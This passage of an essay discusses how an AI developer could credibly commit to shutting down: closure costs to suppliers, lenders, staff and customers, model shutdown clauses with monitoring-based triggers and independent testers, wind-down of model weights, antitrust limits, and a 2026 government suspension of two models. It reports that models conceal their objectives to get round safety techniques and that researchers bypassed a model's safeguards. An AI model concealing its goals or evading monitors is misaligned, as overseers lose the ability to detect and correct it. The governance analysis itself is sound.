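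Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments overstates what suppliers could demand if it closed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that depends on contractual conditions or can be terminated, which leaves about $682 billion. If suppliers resold the unused capacity for three-quarters of the agreed price, they would be short by about $170 billion, leaving aside the many years over which the payments fall due. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, which raised at most another $93.5 billion, so it could cover that shortfall and have something left for stockholders. If suppliers recovered only half the price, the shortfall would be about $341 billion, more than Anthropic could pay.

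These recovery rates are invented, but they illustrate a problem with closing as a warning. If rivals ignored the closure, they would want the spare chips and data centres, and the suppliers would lose little. If governments responded by restricting the training of new models, demand for computing power could fall, and the suppliers would lose far more. A closure that succeeded politically would therefore be more likely to bankrupt the company and put its trained models up for sale.

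Suppliers that have borrowed money to build data centres could pass their losses on to their lenders. Both the suppliers and the lenders would have a reason to ask the government to keep Anthropic open.

Customers would have to move their work to another company's models, and those who had built products on Claude might need months to switch. They would probably ask for a transition period, and a developer could offer one by keeping its existing models running after it stopped training new ones. Customers can also weaken a company's standards long before anyone considers closing it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI face competition from Chinese models that may answer almost any question, and she wondered whether the two companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails".

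If a developer closed, employees who own shares would be paid last, along with other stockholders, including some charitable causes. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would lose most or all of its value if the company closed.

### What Anthropic tells investors

On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that it is a PBC, calls its governance structure "novel" and refers them to a section on the structure's risks. Buyers therefore knew that the directors might accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, but had much less reason to expect that the directors might give up profits altogether. Before 2023, OpenAI was blunter. It told investors that they could lose everything and that the mission came first.

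Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried in its filing to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. In his view, it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may help sell shares, but if the board later wanted to shut the company down, investors could say that nobody had prepared them for it.

The filing contains some material such a board could use. According to Nolan, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks. Anthropic acknowledges that people at the company share the fear of an existential catastrophe. It also warns that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover, which gives directors a financial reason for caution as well as a moral one.

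Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If it does, the board's evidence could become less clear as the danger grew, and investors, suppliers and employees who wanted the company to stay open would find it easier to dispute the case for closing.

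Before the share sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic was a PBC. The shares still rose 19 per cent, from $83 at the sale to $98.85 by the end of November. Investors may have decided that the mission was worth its cost, or they may have assumed that it would never cost them much. The price cannot show how they would value a promise to shut down, because Anthropic has not made one.

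### Staff who want to slow down

Some of the pressure from employees now favors caution. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

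This is a problem for the theory of amoral drift, because owning shares has evidently not led every employee to advocate faster growth. But neither the letter nor the report shows that staff would support closing their own company. The signatories asked for government action, which could slow every developer without much changing their market positions. An employee could want that and still oppose a shutdown that sent customers to a rival. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may also want the company to keep working on it until it is safe.

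Employees who want their company to stop training dangerous models have less leverage than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Microsoft was offering those staff the same kind of work, so they had little to lose by leaving together. No company has made a similar offer to researchers who refuse to train dangerous models. If they resign one at a time, their colleagues can carry on and the company can hire replacements.

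A developer may also need to replace fewer of the employees who leave. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. In 2023, losing 700 people would have left OpenAI's directors with almost nothing to run. A developer whose models do most of the work could survive a similar walkout, whether its employees were protesting against a closure or demanding one.

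## How could a shutdown clause be written to work?

The wording of a shutdown clause can limit how much investors, staff and suppliers have to argue about, though it cannot make them want a closure. The three model clauses below are invented examples.

1. The bare promise: "The company will close if the interest of humanity requires it."
2. The review clause: "Every six months the board will consider whether humanity would be better served if the company ended its frontier work, and will publish its answer and its reasons within 30 days."
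3. The test clause: "The company may train frontier models only while its monitoring catches at least 95 per cent of the harmful actions that a named outside body induces its newest model to attempt. If that body reports a lower figure, the company loses the power to train frontier models and must carry out its wind-down plan."

Suppose a developer has just trained the most capable model in the world. Its staff have begun to use the model, but customers have not. Outside testers run 400 tasks in which they induce the model to attempt something harmful, such as hiding a software flaw. The company's monitoring catches 300 of the attempts. Nobody knows whether the fault lies in the monitoring, which engineers might fix in weeks, or in the model itself. One rival will probably have an equally capable model in four months, and another in six.

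The bare promise might have no effect. Nobody has to show the board the testers' report, and the directors have no deadline for discussing it. If one of them raises it, the others can answer that two rivals will have a similar model in four months, so humanity needs a careful company to stay and solve the problem. A director who wants to close can cite the same four months as time that a public warning might gain. The clause provides no way to settle the argument, so the company carries on.

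The review clause at least requires the board to consider shutting down, and directors who must publish their reasons may think harder about them. But if the last review ended a month before the testers reported, the next is five months away, and by then one rival has caught up. The board can also decide to continue and publish a carefully worded justification that its lawyers have checked. Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a developer could adopt a review clause without changing its habits much. That makes the clause easy to accept, but also suggests it would seldom change a decision.

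Only the test clause takes the decision away from the directors. The figure is 75 per cent, below the limit of 95, so the company must stop, even if the whole problem was a software bug that could have been fixed within days. Four months later the first rival has an equally capable model and no such clause, so the shutdown may have done the world very little good.

### The trigger and the judge

A second test would deal with much of the risk from bugs and flukes. In the earlier example, a test is right 90 per cent of the time and is applied in 100 situations, 10 of which call for a closure. With one test, half of the closures are mistakes. If the company closes only after failing two tests whose errors are independent, it closes rightly in about eight situations and wrongly in about one, but it misses two of the ten real dangers instead of one. In practice the errors would not be fully independent,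 because a model that can fool one test may fool a similar one, so the second test should use different people and methods.

A first failure could then trigger a reversible suspension of training and all use of the new model, and give the company's engineers 90 days for repairs. Only a second failure would end frontier work. In the scenario, the 90 days fit within the four-month lead. The directors would keep some of the flexibility that opponents of binding promises value, but they couldn't extend the repair period indefinitely.

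An observable trigger also leaves gaps. A clause about monitoring does not cover the theft of a model, or a fully monitored model that gives excellent help with biological weapons. Drafters can add more tests, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. The sensible remedy is to combine the second and third clauses, with tests for known dangers and a board review for the rest, and to let the testers call a special review at any time.

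Developers tend to get better at whatever they are tested on, so the testers need to keep their tasks secret and change them often. But Delaware law requires a certificate of incorporation to explain clearly how an outside event changes a company's powers. The certificate could state the measure and the limit, and let the testers choose the tasks.

The testers need to see what the company's own researchers see. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving that access to outside evaluators from organisations such as METR, who would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. He compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. They would be well placed to notice if a company delayed a test or quietly gave the testers an easier model.

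Testers who have access may still not be independent, however. Karpf writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and this applies to testers who depend on the developer for their income. A company that could replace its testers each year could avoid the clause without amending it, by hiring people less likely to fail the company. The testers' appointment therefore needs as much protection as the clause itself, for example a fixed term of several years, fees paid in advance, and dismissal only with the mission guardian's consent.

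Even independent testers might hesitate to announce that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars must close. They would find it easier to report a number honestly. The clause should therefore require them to report only the number, and should itself specify the consequence.

### Binding a company before the stakes are known

A developer can accept a shutdown clause much more easily early on. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to profits, proposing that a developer promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI before it has a serious prospect of earning them. The developer would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

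Suppose a company made a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output was $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion that year, and its board would struggle to justify giving away so much once the money had arrived. But the expected present cost of the promise in 2019 was only about $650 million, assuming a 1 per cent chance of ever earning such a profit (these sums are in 2010 dollars). That was roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise would be lawful because American courts judge directors' decisions by what they could have expected at the time. They compare it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

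By the same reasoning, a shutdown clause is cheaper to adopt early. If a clause has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out a company, its expected cost is about $50 million to the owners of a $1 billion start-up and about $50 billion to the owners of a $1 trillion company. It is too late for OpenAI and Anthropic to adopt one cheaply, but a new developer still can.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies that signed the Windfall Clause always to gain from earning more, and to stay competitive with companies that had not signed. A shutdown clause fails both conditions as soon as it is triggered. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models an AI race and finds that developers often benefit from joining a Windfall Clause, and rarely wish to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals are. That is encouraging for promises to share profits, but it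 is little evidence about whether developers would make or keep a promise to shut down.

Under the Windfall Clause, companies would also owe small sums as their profits approached the windfall level, which would show that they meant to pay and would reveal faults in the arrangement. A shutdown clause could likewise have an early threshold that triggered a two-week halt. If the company evaded the halt, everyone would learn of the problem while the stakes were still fairly low. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried about evasion through loopholes and clever accounting. A company could evade a shutdown clause by moving the training to a subsidiary or licensing the research to a partner, so the clause has to cover both.

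Investors who buy shares after the clause is in the certificate have accepted it, but lenders have not, because their rights come from their own contracts. Loan agreements commonly let a lender demand its money back if the borrower stops doing business, so a company that obeyed its clause could be bankrupt within weeks, with its models for sale. To prevent this, the company would have to get each lender to agree, when it borrows, that a triggered halt is not a default and that the lender can never seize model weights. In return, lenders who saw a 2 per cent chance each year of a halt that cost them half their money would want about one percentage point more in interest, or $100 million a year on a debt of $10 billion. Suppliers of computing power could agree on a cancellation fee in the same way.

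### What happens to the models, the staff and the customers

If a shutdown clause only requires the company to close, it leaves the most dangerous decisions to people who are about to lose their jobs. The company needs to write a wind-down plan long before anyone uses it.

The plan should deal with the weights first, since they are easy to copy. No choice would be worse than selling them to a rival. In the scenario, a sale would immediately give the rival four months behind a model that the testers had found nobody could reliably oversee, and would undo the delay that the closure was supposed to create. Publishing the weights would be just as bad, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

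Destroying the weights prevents their theft but also destroys evidence. Researchers will need the model to learn why the monitoring failed, and a government deciding whether to believe the warning may want to examine it too. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one copy offline for a year, usable only if two of three independent keyholders agree, and then destroy it. The company would immediately delete all other copies, including versions saved during training and any held by partners such as cloud providers. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

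Safety researchers could move to a nonprofit that studies older models. The company would have to fund the nonprofit while business was good, since creditors can ask a court to recover gifts made by a failing company. It would be harder to keep the engineers who built the dangerous model from joining a rival, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. The plan can offer these engineers two years' pay to do something else, and some will accept, but others will go to a rival.

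Customers could keep using the older models that passed their tests for perhaps a year while they moved to other providers. Their fees would help pay the keyholders, the guards and the debts.

The chips matter less than the weights but could still help a rival. Leased chips go back to their owners, who may lease them to whoever pays most. The company can offer the chips it owns to universities or hospitals first, but this would raise less money and its creditors might object. Under OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, the company would instead help another developer finish building AGI. After a shutdown, that could make sense only if the other developer had passed the test that the closing company failed.

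### Promises that depend on rivals

None of this fixes the test clause's worst fault in the scenario, which is that the two rivals carry on after the leader stops. A company could instead promise to follow the clause once its main rivals have adopted the same one. It could then sign first without putting itself at a disadvantage, because the clause would not bind it until the others signed. If both rivals had signed, each would also have to stop when it reached a model it could not oversee, so the leader could stop without losing the race to them.

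A shutdown clause should bind a developer once its rivals have adopted the clause, without requiring them to stop first, because if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. If the clause required every rival to sign, a single refusal would release the rest. Drafters could bring it into force when, say, four of the five leading developers had signed, but the fifth would gain a great deal by staying out. Each company would also need to know that the others were obeying. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

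American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and ProMarket warns that even a well-meant safety alliance of AI companies risks breaking it. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They want triple damages and an injunction.

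The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and contains no leaked emails. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other leaders' public replies as the acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

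The complaint is only one side's case, and applauding an essay is far from signing a contract. But a clause that takes effect when named rivals adopt the same clause looks much more like an offer awaiting acceptance than anything Amodei wrote. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. An unconditional clause therefore carries the least antitrust risk, but it is also the one a company has the most reason to fear signing.

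Congress could remove the risk with an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to add one to a defence bill. An exemption looks unlikely, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whose headline says the administration called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

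Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One of them doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Professional Engineers*. An engineers' society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the Court rejected that defense. Courts could likewise reject the defense that developers agreed to stop training because competition makes AI dangerous.

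Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Before adopting a conditional clause, a developer could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a plan. A standards body could write the test, and each company could then decide alone whether to adopt it. A developer could also promise to accept the test clause when Congress imposes it on every frontier developer, so rivals would not have to agree on anything between themselves. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include testing, auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, so such a law is at least under discussion. But the promise would have no effect until Congress passed the law, and would add little to it afterward.

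### When the government switched off two models

Governments can also force a developer to stop, as the American government briefly did in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for general use, while Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small group of trusted organisations working on computer security. Officials had unsuccessfully asked the company to hold the models back, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

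At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was cutting off everyone to make sure it complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

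Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Amazon was both a large investor in Anthropic and a seller of competing models. S&P Global (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

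On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July both models were back. The withdrawal led to a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. Bove (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the industry otherwise returned to where it was before.

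The episode shows that a government can do within hours, and without asking directors or stockholders, what a developer has just refused to do. It also shows how badly this can go without a trigger fixed in advance. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order arbitrary because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after the release. Given the government's earlier quarrels with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that even in October the administration had not published its new framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models it covered.

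A private clause could set the measure, the limit and the judge years ahead, before anyone knew which company or administration would find the result inconvenient. It could also go further than the June order, which concerned access to two models and left Anthropic free to train their successors. It could require the company to stop training, fund its safety staff, give customers time to leave and keep the weights from any buyer. This might frighten investors less than developers assume. Investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares five months after learning that the government could switch off its best product overnight, although the June order never threatened the whole company.

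But no clause in one company's certificate can bind its competitors. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government did ask OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In the scenario, the rivals four and six months behind would need the same order as the leader, and only a government could issue it.
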